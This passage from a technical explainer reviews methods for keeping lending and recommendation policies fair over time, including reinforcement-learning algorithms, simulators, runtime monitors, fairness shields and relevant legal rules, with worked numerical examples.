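A lender with only a few credit bands that knew every reward and transition probability could calculate its best policy directly. Let $x_g(s,a)$ be the discounted number of years in which a member of group $g$ is in state $s$ and receives decision $a$, and let $w_g$ be the group's share of the population. The lender then solves

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\; \sum_g w_g J_g,\qquad J_g=\sum_{s,a}R_g(s,a)\,x_g(s,a),\qquad |J_A-J_B|\le\varepsilon,$$

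$$\sum_a x_g(s',a)=\mu_g(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P_g(s'\mid s,a)\,x_g(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s' \text{ and } g.$$

The last line ensures that people are in a state only if they started there or moved there. Dividing $x_g(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of each decision. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Deng and colleagues note that the algorithm of Wen, Bastani and Topcu also reduces to a linear program when the number of states is finite.

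In World T, if refused applicants stay in Low, the program can narrow the gap only by lowering group A's return. If the groups are the same size, each 0.1 reduction in the permitted gap lowers the average return by 0.05.

The linear program that Chi and colleagues print is different and unsuitable for this purpose, because it allows a group's value to be higher than any policy could earn. For World T with $\varepsilon=0$, it gives both groups a return of 1.667, although B can't get more than 0.833.

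Real lenders rarely know the transition probabilities, and a state that includes income, savings and payment history has too many values to list. The methods below learn from data instead.

### Testing the environment, then planning

Deng and colleagues' InsightFair builds a simulated copy of the environment from records and tries out decisions there. It extends PETS, an existing algorithm with no fairness goal, and repeats these steps:

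1. Train several models to predict the reward and next state from a group's present state, the decision and the group's identity. Using several models helps to show how uncertain the predictions are.
2. Use the models and the records to estimate the natural direct effects of group membership on the reward and the next state.
3. If the environment appears fair and the groups' present states are close, draw many candidate sequences of decisions that apply to both groups. Otherwise, draw separate sequences for each group.
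4. Simulate each candidate for a fixed number of steps. Score it by its predicted return minus a weight $\lambda$ times the predicted return gap. Draw new candidates that resemble the best ones, and repeat.
5. Carry out only the first decision of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again. Add the new records to the data.

Anyone who implements InsightFair from the paper should check the flag that passes the test result to the planner. The pseudocode's main loop sets the flag to 0 for a fair environment and 1 for an unfair one. But in both the text and the pseudocode, the planner makes the same decision for both groups when the flag is 1 and their states are close. Implemented literally, the algorithm would treat the groups alike only in unfair environments, the reverse of what Deng and colleagues intend.

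The printed score also subtracts the signed gap rather than its size. If the planner counts both groups' returns equally, the score is

$$J_A+J_B-\lambda(J_A-J_B)=(1-\lambda)J_A+(1+\lambda)J_B.$$

With $\lambda$ above 1, lowering A's return always improves this score, even after A has fallen behind. In World T, the lender would refuse everyone in A's low band, cutting A's return to zero. If the score penalized the size of the gap, as it should, the lender would stop when A's return had fallen to B's 0.833. With $\lambda$ below 1, it would refuse nobody. So in World T, where approval decisions can only lower A's return, a penalty on the size of the gap either does nothing or closes the gap.

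Deng and colleagues compared InsightFair with PETS and two variants in the allocation and lending simulators described earlier. Fair-A draws common decisions for both groups, and Fair-S penalizes differences between the groups' states. The groups started in the same state, but one had an advantage in both rewards and transitions.

In the allocation environment, averaged over five runs, InsightFair had a slightly lower return than PETS and Fair-A but a much smaller return gap. Fair-S also narrowed the gap but lost more return. In the lending environment, InsightFair had the smallest gap and a comparable return, while Fair-A did worst because it could not adapt to the groups' different dynamics. Because the reward there is the bank's profit, the smaller gap doesn't mean that borrowers gained equally.

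PETS can already make different decisions for each group, so InsightFair's smaller gaps in these unfair environments must come from the penalty. An algorithm with the penalty but no fairness test might have done as well. The test matters when the environment is fair. Deng and colleagues removed the reward and transition disparities and gave one group a slightly better start. In the allocation environment, InsightFair then made the same decisions for both groups in most steps, whereas PETS treated them differently throughout. In lending, Fair-A treated the groups alike from the beginning, but their states diverged. Fair-S brought the states closer but kept treating the groups differently.

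InsightFair penalizes the return gap, so it can respond to a disparity in rewards, transitions or starting conditions if some available decision affects the gap. Lear and Zhang's training method instead penalizes the gap in qualification gain.

### Bringing the groups to the same states

Chi and colleagues designed their method for recommender systems, where a state is a user's whole history and there are enormously many possible states. If two groups have the same rewards and the system treats people in the same state alike, Chi and colleagues' bound on the return gap reduces to its third term, the distance between the groups' state visitation distributions. The method is meant to reduce that distance.

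The method starts from a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run return of each decision in the current state. The system usually makes the decision with the highest estimate, but occasionally makes a random one to keep learning. Chi and colleagues add a network for each group, called a *feature extractor*, that turns a user's state into a list of numbers for the shared Q-network.

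Training alternates between adjusting all the networks to predict returns more accurately and adjusting the extractors so that their outputs for the two groups have similar distributions. In each round of the second step, the algorithm changes only the extractor of the group with the higher return, partly to limit harm to the other group. Chi and colleagues tried two measures of the difference between the distributions. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, one group's outputs would have to move to match the other's. The maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar outputs are within each group with how similar they are across groups.

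Chi and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, which has about a million film ratings, and Book-Crossing, which has more than a million book ratings. A simulated system made 32 recommendations to each user, and the reward was the user's rating. The groups were men and women, or older and younger users, and they cut one group's data to a tenth to imitate an unbalanced population. Most users have rated only a few items, so the simulator filled in missing ratings with predictions, which means the return gap is largely a gap in predicted ratings.

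In all three comparisons, running the second task more often narrowed the return gap and lowered the overall return. The maximum mean discrepancy gave steadier training than the Wasserstein distance, with slightly higher returns and slightly larger gaps. Chi and colleagues also tried learning a separate policy for each group and matching the distributions of states and decisions together, but training was less stable and took more computation.

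The method assumes that the groups' reward functions are nearly equal because it cannot change them. In World R, the groups' states already match, so the method would have nothing to adjust. In the recommender system, the assumption means that two users from different groups with the same history would give the same film similar ratings. If younger users rated everything lower, matching the groups' states would not remove the gap.

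Matching the extractors' output is also weaker than matching the states. In World T, an extractor that produced the same numbers for both bands would make the distributions identical, even though A still spent twice as much discounted time in High as B. The first training task discourages this, because the Q-network must distinguish the bands to predict returns, but it doesn't rule it out. Because each group has its own extractor, two users with the same history can also receive different recommendations. When they do, the policy term of the bound is not zero, although the argument for the method requires it to be.

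State alignment is best suited to transition and starting disparities, although even there it may work by holding the better-off group back.

### Training on corrected records

In the opioid trial, patients' pain reports might reflect their group as well as their pain, so Wang and colleagues correct the records before training a policy on them. For each patient, they estimate the states and rewards that patient would have had in each group, given the same past decisions.

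The calculation must go one period at a time. Take the member of B whose credit score was 640 and whose estimated score as a member of A was 690. Suppose that in the records, the average next score after a loan is $0.9\times\text{score}+80$ in group A and $0.9\times\text{score}+60$ in group B. She gets a loan, and her next score is 650.

1. As a member of B, her predicted score was $0.9\times640+60=636$. She did 14 points better.
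2. As a member of A, her predicted score would have been $0.9\times690+80=701$.
3. Adding the same 14 points gives 715, so her new pair of scores is (715, 650).

The difference between her two scores has grown from 50 to 65 points because the method carries forward the effect of group membership on her earlier score and adds this year's effect. The lender has to keep both scores on file to repeat the calculation next year.

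The method treats rewards in the same way, then averages each person's estimated rewards across groups, weighted by group size. The corrected states make the policy counterfactually fair, while the corrected rewards help the algorithm find the fair policy with the highest return. Wang and colleagues proved that if the environment does not change over time, the best such policy needs only the latest set of states, not the whole history. An analyst can therefore train it with an existing algorithm. Wang and colleagues used fitted Q iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of each decision's long-run return.

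Step 3 relies on the *additive-noise assumption* that unrecorded influences add the same number of points in either group. It also requires that no unrecorded factor affect both the decision and what follows. This second condition held in the opioid trial because its algorithm made decisions only from recorded information.

The trial, PowerED, provided data on 207 patients over 12 weeks. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 80% of the data and evaluated them on the rest. For each of education, age, sex and ethnicity, they estimated how often a patient's type of call would change if that characteristic changed. The estimates were between 39% and 61% for a policy that used the characteristic directly. This policy gave more treatment to patients who were younger, more educated, male or non-Hispanic. Leaving the characteristic out reduced the estimates to between 8% and 21%, and correcting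 the records reduced them further, to between 6% and 16%.

The correction appeared to have little effect on the return. For ethnicity, the estimated return was 56.93 with the correction, compared with 56.87 for the policy that used ethnicity and 57.00 for the one that left it out. However, choosing calls at random gave 56.54, less than 1% below the best policy, so the small effect may only mean that these data show little difference between any of the policies. The fairness figures are also estimates, since nobody observed what calls a patient would have received in another group.

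### Matching ranks instead of adding points

The additive-noise assumption fails if scores are more spread out in one group than in the other. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) replaces it with a weaker assumption. Unrecorded influences may affect each state or reward in any way, as long as a single number can summarize them and a higher number always means a higher state or reward in every group. A person's rank among comparable people is then the same whichever group she belongs to.

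Suppose next year's scores for people like her in group B follow a bell curve with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 20. In group A, the mean is 650 and the standard deviation is 40. A member of B who scores 620 is one standard deviation above the mean, at the 84th percentile. The additive method estimates her score as a member of A at 670, while matching percentiles gives 690. If the two groups had the same spread, both methods would give the same answer.

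The analyst estimates the whole distribution of next states for each group, previous state and decision, instead of only its average. As before, she works forward one period at a time. Estimating the whole distribution takes more computation, especially when the state has many parts, because each part usually needs its own set of models.

In simulations where the noise was not additive, the new method produced fairer policies than every alternative except random choice, and they became fairer with more data. They earned less reward than policies that used all the original information. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues then returned to the PowERED data and estimated how often a decision would change with the patient's characteristic. The table shows their estimates, averaged over 50 runs.

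| Characteristic | Policy uses it | Policy leaves it out | Additive correction | Rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 45% | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| Ethnicity | 46% | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Age | 35% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Sex | 66% | 6% | 7% | 9% |

Rank matching did best for education and ethnicity, but for sex it did slightly worse than leaving sex out, possibly because sex had little connection with reported pain in these data, so the correction removed little bias and added estimation errors. The comparison also favours the new method, because Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used it to estimate the counterfactual states in the fairness measure.

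The weaker assumption still fails if an unrecorded influence helps one group and harms the other. Like the additive method, rank matching doesn't suit data with two credit bands, because the records don't show how people rank within a band.

Both methods suit cases where group membership has distorted the record on which decisions depend, but they do not aim to equalise returns.

### Changing what happens after a decision

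The methods described so far change who receives which decision. A lender or government can also change what happens after the decision, for example by training borrowers or by helping refused applicants improve their records. Zhang, Tu and colleagues, whose 2020 model of qualification appeared in the previous section, compared the two kinds of intervention.

Their result makes it possible to calculate in advance whether selection alone can equalise the groups. As before, $T_{yd}$ is the chance of being qualified next time, where $y=1$ for someone qualified now and $d=1$ for someone approved. If approval either helps both qualified and unqualified people or discourages both, threshold policies can bring a group's long-run qualified share $q$ to any value that satisfies

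$$\frac{1-\max(T_{11},T_{10})}{\max(T_{01},T_{00})}\;\le\;\frac{1-q}{q}\;\le\;\frac{1-\min(T_{11},T_{10})}{\min(T_{01},T_{00})}.$$

The equation for the long-run share shows that this range applies to the ratio of unqualified to qualified people, not to $q$ itself as the paper states. If the two groups' ranges don't overlap, no pair of thresholds can make the groups equally qualified.

In the earlier leg-up example, where approval helps people become or stay qualified, the qualified share of A can range from 44% to 83%, and that of B from 17% to 62.5%. The two shares can be equal, but only at 62.5% or below. Without a fairness test, 78% of A was qualified, so the lender would have to lower A's share to make them equal.

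Suppose support after approval raised a qualified B member's chance of staying qualified from 0.7 to 0.9, the same as in A. B's upper limit would rise to 83%, and both groups could reach 78%. The lender would still have to approve about two thirds of B's unqualified applicants to bring B to 78%, losing money on each. If help for refused applicants also raised an unqualified B member's chance of becoming qualified from 0.1 to 0.4, the groups' transitions would be identical. The lender's ordinary profit-maximizing policy would then bring both groups to 78%, with no special thresholds.

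Better transitions can raise both groups' qualified shares and still widen the gap. In simulations based on American credit scores, Zhang, Tu and colleagues gave Black and white borrowers the same transitions and raised the chance that an unqualified borrower becomes qualified after approval. This always raised repayment rates. But it further widened the racial gap when the lender applied equality of opportunity and qualified people who were refused loans seldom stayed qualified. Support for everyone can therefore work against a lender's fairness test, so an analyst should simulate the two together.

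The effect of changing the policy depends even more on the transitions. In a simulation based on reoffending data, Zhang, Tu and colleagues raised the threshold for detention, so that fewer people were detained. Among the cases that settled at a stable level, this lowered the long-run reoffending rate in 99% when detention made later offending more likely, and in none when detention made it less likely. When detention had opposite effects on people who had and had not reoffended, the rate fell in 37% or 79% of cases, depending on which group detention made less likely to offend.

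### What it costs the decision-maker

A lender may accept a narrower gap only if it knows what it would give up. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026), the *price of fairness* is the largest share of profit that a fairness limit could cost in any population the model allows:

$$\text{PoF}=\max_{\text{populations}}\left(1-\frac{\text{best profit within the limit}}{\text{best profit without it}}\right).$$

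The groups' average scores after the decisions may differ by at most $\alpha$. People with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups, and their scores change by the same amounts. The model therefore covers a starting disparity, but not a reward or transition disparity.

For a single round of decisions, Jabbari and Wang proved that the price approaches 100% as $\alpha$ approaches zero, even when the groups' score distributions are almost identical. For example, suppose 10 of A's 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, and everyone else in both groups has a 60% chance. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, while a repayment adds 75 points to a score and a default subtracts 150. Only those 10 applicants are profitable, and lending to them would earn 5 in total and raise A's average score by 5.25 points.

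If the groups' averages already differ by exactly $\alpha$, the lender can't make any of these loans without breaking the limit. Lending to weaker members of A would bring A's average back down, but the lender would lose more on those loans than it earns from the strong applicants. It therefore loses all its profit, although the groups differ in only a tenth of their members. If the limit were 1 point higher, the lender could make about a fifth of the loans and would lose 81% of its profit.

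Jabbari and Wang found that, over many rounds, the price of narrowing the gap can fall to almost nothing. They divide applicants by the expected effect of a loan, which may make a profit and raise the applicant's score, raise the score but lose money, or do neither. Their *investment policy* lends to the first two kinds of applicant in both groups. As borrowers succeed, their scores climb towards the maximum, where lending to them is most profitable, and the early losses become a shrinking share of the total.

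This argument holds only if the lender gives enough weight to future earnings. Suppose it loses 0.5 on an applicant in each of the first three years and then earns 0.5 a year indefinitely. If later years count as much as the first, as in Jabbari and Wang's model, the lender breaks even at the end of the sixth year and is ahead from then on. With a discount factor of 0.8, the investment is worth only 0.06 in total. With a factor of 0.75, it loses 0.31.

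The formal guarantees also need strong assumptions. When scores change after every loan, the long-run price is at most proportional to the chance of default, but only if that chance is tiny for everyone the policy selects and each repayment cuts it by at least two thirds. With the profits above, lending to anyone that safe would already be profitable, so the theorem would not cover any loan made at an expected loss. The permitted gap must also exceed a minimum that depends on the groups' initial scores. The theorem therefore doesn't show that near-exact equality, which is so expensive in one round, becomes cheap over many.

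A second theorem shows that, with 99% probability, the gap can be narrowed without any loss. It requires the lender to select each person many times before each change to that person's score. If a success adds 2 points and a failure subtracts 1, over 100 rounds the lender would have to select each person at least 70 times before each change.

Jabbari and Wang tested the investment policy in a simulation that did not meet all these conditions. They followed a million artificial applicants for 100 rounds and compared the policy with three others. One maximized immediate profit, one kept the expected gap in average scores within a small limit, and one forced that gap to zero in every round. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than any of the others.

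A transition disparity can make the loss from closing the gap permanent. In World T, with groups of equal size, closing the gap by refusing members of A makes the average applicant lose one third of their return, which falls from 1.25 to 0.833. The loss persists because the refusals reduce the long-run share of people in High, across both groups, from 39% to 29%.

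## Simulating a policy before use and checking it afterwards

What a lender gives up to close a gap depends on how people respond to a new policy, but a lender's records usually come from a single policy. Palit and colleagues point out that standard credit datasets have the same limitation, because each is a snapshot of one acceptance rule. Testing several rules on real applicants would produce better data, but researchers would have to include rules they expect to do harm, some of which fair-lending law would forbid. A simulator lets a lender try policies on artificial applicants first.

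D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues argued for this approach in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), using ML-fairness-gym, the simulators that Deng and colleagues later adapted. Their lending simulation followed the same applicants over many rounds, whereas Liu and colleagues had studied a single round. As Palit and colleagues summarize the results, a lender that satisfied equality of opportunity in every round harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a lender that only maximized profit did not. Analysing a single round did not predict this result, even though the pool of applicants never changed.

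### Eutopia: a population that responds to the lender

In Eutopia, Palit and colleagues' simulator, the pool of applicants does change. It starts with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose wealth comes from a model of American income data. Men start with $13,200 more on average. Loans average about $30,000. A borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan, or about $5,100 on an average loan, and the lender earns 18% interest. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the whole loan and the borrower's wealth stays the same. The lender therefore breaks even at a default risk of $0.18/1.18$, or about 15%. Within each group, the chance of default ranges from 25% for the poorest person to 5% for the richest.

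Lending affects who applies in two ways. Each approval briefly makes other members of the borrower's group more likely to apply. Members of richer groups also apply more often, at a basic rate proportional to

$$1+2\left(\frac{\text{group's average wealth}}{\text{overall average wealth}}-1\right),$$

with a lower limit. If men's average wealth is 10% above the overall average and women's is 10% below, the values are 1.2 and 0.8, so men apply 50% more often. They then receive more loans, become richer and apply more often still. A starting disparity in this way creates a transition disparity, because a man and a woman with equal wealth have different chances of applying for the next loan.

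The lender learns its policy by reinforcement learning. One version of the algorithm ignores how the lender's policy changes who applies, while a "performative" version accounts for it. Each version trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, then kept learning while it made loans for another 3,000 episodes. Palit and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times.

The version that ignored the response ended up approving nearly everyone under five of the six fairness goals they tried. Approving everyone treats men and women alike, but under that rule men's wealth grew ten times as fast as women's and the gap reached about $3.3 million per person. The performative version did better:

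| What the lender maximized | Profit, relative to the first row | Final wealth gap, in $1,000s | Growth in men's wealth relative to women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Profit, with a penalty on the approval gap among creditworthy applicants | 99% | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Profit, with a self-adjusting penalty on the wealth gap | 17% | 72 | 1.06 times |
| Profit, with a fixed penalty on the wealth gap | 65% | 46.5 | 1.05 times |

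### Why the penalty on the approval gap stopped working

The weight on the penalty in the second row changes after every episode, rising if the approval gap among creditworthy applicants exceeds 10 percentage points and falling if the gap is smaller. The weight starts at 0.5, and with a gap of 1 point it falls by 0.09 per episode, so it would be close to zero after six episodes. In the simulation, it reached its minimum within 40 episodes and stayed there for almost all of the remaining time, so the lender was in effect maximizing profit alone.

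The approval gap stayed small because it depends only on people who apply. The lender approved about 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. The average man received 318 loans and the average woman 80. With 11% of loans in default, the extra 238 loans were worth about $238\times5.1\times0.89=1{,}080$ thousand dollars, which is almost the whole dollar gap. The share of women who received a loan in each episode also fell, from 5% to 7% early on to less than 2% by the end, compared with 12% of men. About a fifth of women and a quarter of men never received a loan.

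A penalty on the wealth gap is harder to satisfy permanently, because a group that gets ahead in wealth applies more often, which reopens the gap. The self-adjusting weight rose to its maximum and then swung between its maximum and minimum. Under it, the lender approved three quarters of applications, including many risky ones, and earned little. With the weight fixed at 1.87, the lender approved 59% of men's and 58% of women's applications and chose safer borrowers, so it earned far more. Both groups kept applying at similar rates, and only 1% of each never received a loan.

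The fall in the gap from 1,087 to 46.5 therefore reflects changes in both what the lender penalized and how it set the penalty's weight. With self-adjusting weights in both cases, the gap falls to 72, but the lender gives up more than four fifths of its profit.

These averages also hide differences between runs. Palit and colleagues averaged men's and women's wealth over ten runs before subtracting, so runs in which men led offset runs in which women did. With the self-adjusting penalty, the difference between the averages was 72, but the average gap within a run, regardless of which group led, was 252. The figure of 46.5 may also understate the gaps within runs, since its standard deviation across runs was 82.

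A penalty on the gap also needs to apply whichever group is ahead. When the lender instead received a bonus for wealth created in the poorer group, women overtook men and finished about $3.1 million ahead, because the link between wealth and applications favours the wealthier group.

### What the simulator assumes

Palit and colleagues based Eutopia's starting population on income data, but they chose the equations for how people respond. They did not estimate from real applicants how much a refusal discourages people, or how much more often a richer group applies. To test how much the strength of the response matters, they varied it under the self-adjusting penalty on the wealth gap. When they doubled the effects of approvals and repaid loans, the average gap within a run rose from 252 to 1,201, and the lender controlled the gap in some runs but not in others. Halving the effects reduced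 the average gap to 96. The penalty that worked best in Eutopia could therefore fail in a market where people respond more strongly.

Borrowers in Eutopia lose nothing when they default, so a policy that narrows the wealth gap through risky loans never harms the people who default. A person's risk of default also stays the same for life, however rich she becomes.

The lender in Eutopia also has information that a real lender would lack. The performative algorithm learns by simulating a simplified version of the population's response, which a real lender would first have to estimate. Its training reward uses each applicant's true default risk, even for applicants it refuses, which avoids the problem of selective labels. Eutopia is therefore better suited to comparing goals than to predicting what a particular bank would achieve.

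### Finding the settings that matter most

A developer who is unsure about many assumptions can test which of them affect the result. FairSense, the tool that She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) describe in *FairSense*, does this in four steps:

1. The developer lists the settings she controls, such as the lender's rule, and those she doesn't, such as how many points a default takes off a credit score. She gives each a range of values.
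2. FairSense simulates combinations of these values. It repeats each one until the estimated average is accurate to within 5%, with 95% confidence.
3. For each run, it calculates how far unfairness rises above its level in the first step, either on average or at its highest point.
4. A regression estimates how much of the variation in these increases comes from each setting and each pair of settings.

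The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings, so FairSense can choose a small set that still includes every pair of values for any two settings. For ten yes-or-no settings, 12 combinations are enough, instead of all 1,024.

She and colleagues tried the method on three systems. In lending, the choice between maximizing profit and satisfying equality of opportunity explained 77% of the variation in how much the gap in approval rates grew. The gap grew less under profit maximization. The number of points lost on a default explained only about 1% by itself. A developer who saw these lending results would spend less time debating the exact effect of a default and more time choosing the lender's rule. In a system that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, the type of machine-learning model explained 97% of the variation. In predictive policing, the share of crimes that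 police discovered outside the predicted hotspots explained 69%.

The measure used for the lending result subtracts the gap in the first step, so a lender whose approval gap starts at 40 points and stays there scores better than one whose gap grows from 0 to 10. The ranking also depends on which settings the developer varies. She and colleagues varied how much scores change after repayments and defaults, but not whether they change by different amounts in the two groups, so their lending study can't show how much a transition disparity of that kind would matter.

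### Monitoring the gap after launch

No simulator captures everything about a real market, so the lender also has to check the policy while it is in use. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) designed a monitor that updates its estimate of the gap in average credit scores after every loan application. It requires each applicant's group, credit score, loan decision and whether she repaid, but not the lender's policy or how likely people are to repay.

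The average is hard to estimate because it keeps changing while the monitor collects its sample. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the effect of each event on the average is known. If a repayment adds 1 point to a borrower's score and her group has 1,000 members, it raises the group's average by 0.001. The monitor can therefore adjust for changes since it recorded each score. But if a repayment adds fewer points in group B than assumed, the monitor can underestimate the gap. An auditor who suspects a transition disparity should check this assumption first. The monitor also measures only the size of the gap, not its cause.

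The monitor reports a range that should contain the true gap. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes two guarantees for such ranges. A monitor is *pointwise sound* if its range at any given time has, say, a 95% chance of being correct. It is *uniformly sound* if there is a 95% chance that its ranges are correct at all times. A lender that checks a pointwise 95% range every month for five years can expect about three of the 60 ranges to be wrong, and might raise a false alarm. Uniform soundness guards against this however long the monitor runs, but it requires wider ranges. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), which covers systems that do not change, the uniformly sound ranges are wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations.

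### Correcting decisions in real time

Unlike a monitor, a *fairness shield* can overrule the lender's decisions. The shields in *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) take as input each applicant's group, the recommended decision and the cost of changing it. To plan for 100 applicants, the algorithm works backwards from the last one. It rules out any final result that breaks the fairness limit, then finds the lowest-cost way to avoid those results from each earlier point. The only history it needs is a few counts, such as each group's applicants and approvals.

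This shield guarantees that the approval gap at the end of a fixed period is within the limit in every run, not just on average. In tests with four standard datasets, models with a shield never broke the limits, while models without one broke the demographic parity limit in 44% of cases and the equality of opportunity limit in 65%.

Repeating the shield every quarter does not give the same guarantee for the whole year. Suppose 1 member of A and 9 members of B apply in the first quarter, and the lender refuses them all. In the second quarter, 9 members of A and 1 of B apply, and the lender approves them all. The approval gap is zero in each quarter, but over both quarters the lender has approved 90% of A and 10% of B. Cano and colleagues therefore designed another shield that recalculates its plan each period from the full history. It guarantees fairness at the end of each period if enough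 members of both groups apply.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a shield for an unlimited horizon that overrules decisions at random, more often the further the approval gap is from its target. The gap converges to the target if the lender's underlying approval rates stay constant, but if those rates keep changing in unknown ways, a shield of this type can only keep its fairness measure within a range.

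The short-term guarantee is weaker. For a single approval rate with a tolerance of ±10 percentage points, the general bound on the chance of being outside the tolerance at a given moment falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is conservative, and they calculate the exact risk for earlier decisions.

These guarantees cover decisions, not what happens to people afterwards. In the first section's table of approvals, the lender approves 80% of A and 40% of B. To equalise the rates in the long run, an energy shield would have to overturn A's approvals and B's refusals with a probability $q$ that satisfies

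$$0.8(1-q)=0.4+0.6q,$$

which gives $q=0.286$. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 57%. Using the score changes from the earlier example (+75 points for a repayment and −150 for a default), A's average score would rise by 30 points instead of 42, and B's by 11 instead of 21. The approval gap would disappear, but the score gap would still grow by 19 points, compared with 21 without the shield. Group B would gain only half as much as before, because its extra loans would go to low-band applicants, most of whom default.

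### What to log

To find the cause of a gap, an auditor needs more than approval rates. For each person and each year, the lender should record:

- her group and her state before the decision, including every fact the policy uses
- the decision, the version of the policy and the chance of approval it gave her
- the benefit to her and the lender's profit, as separate figures
- her state a year later, even if the lender refused her, where a credit bureau or survey can supply it
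- whether she applied again and, if she did not, her last known state and decision.

An auditor needs the chance of approval to reweight approved applicants, as Valdrighi and colleagues do. The auditor also needs records of people who leave, because their absence can hide a disparity. In World T, 10 of every 100 low-band members of B rise after a loan, compared with 25 of every 100 in A. Suppose the lender sees only those who apply again. If everyone in A applies again but 60 of the 90 members of B who stayed in Low give up, the lender sees 10 people in High out of 40. This is 25%, the same rate as in A, so the lender's records no longer show the transition disparity.

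An auditor can avoid this error by treating "no longer applies" as a separate state. She can then compare how often members of each group enter that state from the same band after the same decision. The table shows how to read the main patterns.

| Pattern in the records | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Groups start in different states, but people in the same state have the same decisions, rewards and next states | Starting disparity | Whether the gap shrinks from year to year |
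| Different approval rates in the same state | Decision disparity | Whether the lender used facts missing from the state |
| Different benefits after the same decision in the same state | Reward disparity | Whether the reward means the same thing in both groups |
| Different next states after the same decision in the same state | Transition disparity | Whether people's history still predicts their next move, which suggests a hidden difference |
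| One group stops applying more often after the same decision in the same state | Transition disparity | Whether its members found another lender |
| One group stops applying more often overall, but not after the same decision in the same state | Starting or decision disparity | Whether more of its members were in low states, or the lender refused them more often in the same state |

In Eutopia, an auditor would find nearly equal approval rates, a starting gap in wealth, and a growing difference in how often men and women with the same wealth apply. Only the difference in applications shows the mechanism that keeps widening the gap.

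### What the rules require

The *four-fifths rule*, the best-known numerical test in American discrimination law, requires far less information. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects members of one race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a single-step version of demographic parity that uses a ratio. If the table of approvals described hiring, B's rate would be 50% of A's, and the employer would fail the test.

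Suppose an employer in World T hires every applicant in High and nobody in Low, and that these decisions don't affect applicants' credit bands. B's hiring rate is 40% of A's in year 2, 50% in year 5 and 57% in the long run. The ratio improves every year even though B's members' lower chance of rising doesn't change. In World R, the ratio is 100% from year 2 onwards, so the employer passes even though B's members get half as much from being in High.

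Under the guidelines, a smaller difference in selection rates can count as adverse impact if the employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged members of one group from applying. Selection rates don't measure this effect, so an employer has a reason to record who stopped applying as well as whom it selected.

The EU's AI Act deals with feedback more directly. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. The requirement was due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind lenders.

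Even then, the clause will not cover every policy that widens a gap. The lender in Eutopia keeps learning, so the clause could apply to it, although a regulator would have to decide whether nearly equal approval rates can count as biased outputs. A lender in World T that approves everyone under a fixed rule does not keep learning, so the clause would not apply, however wide the gap between the groups grows.

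The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks must keep them under financial-services rules instead. Six months would be too short for a lender that sees its applicants every January, because the log would contain no transition from one year's state to the next.
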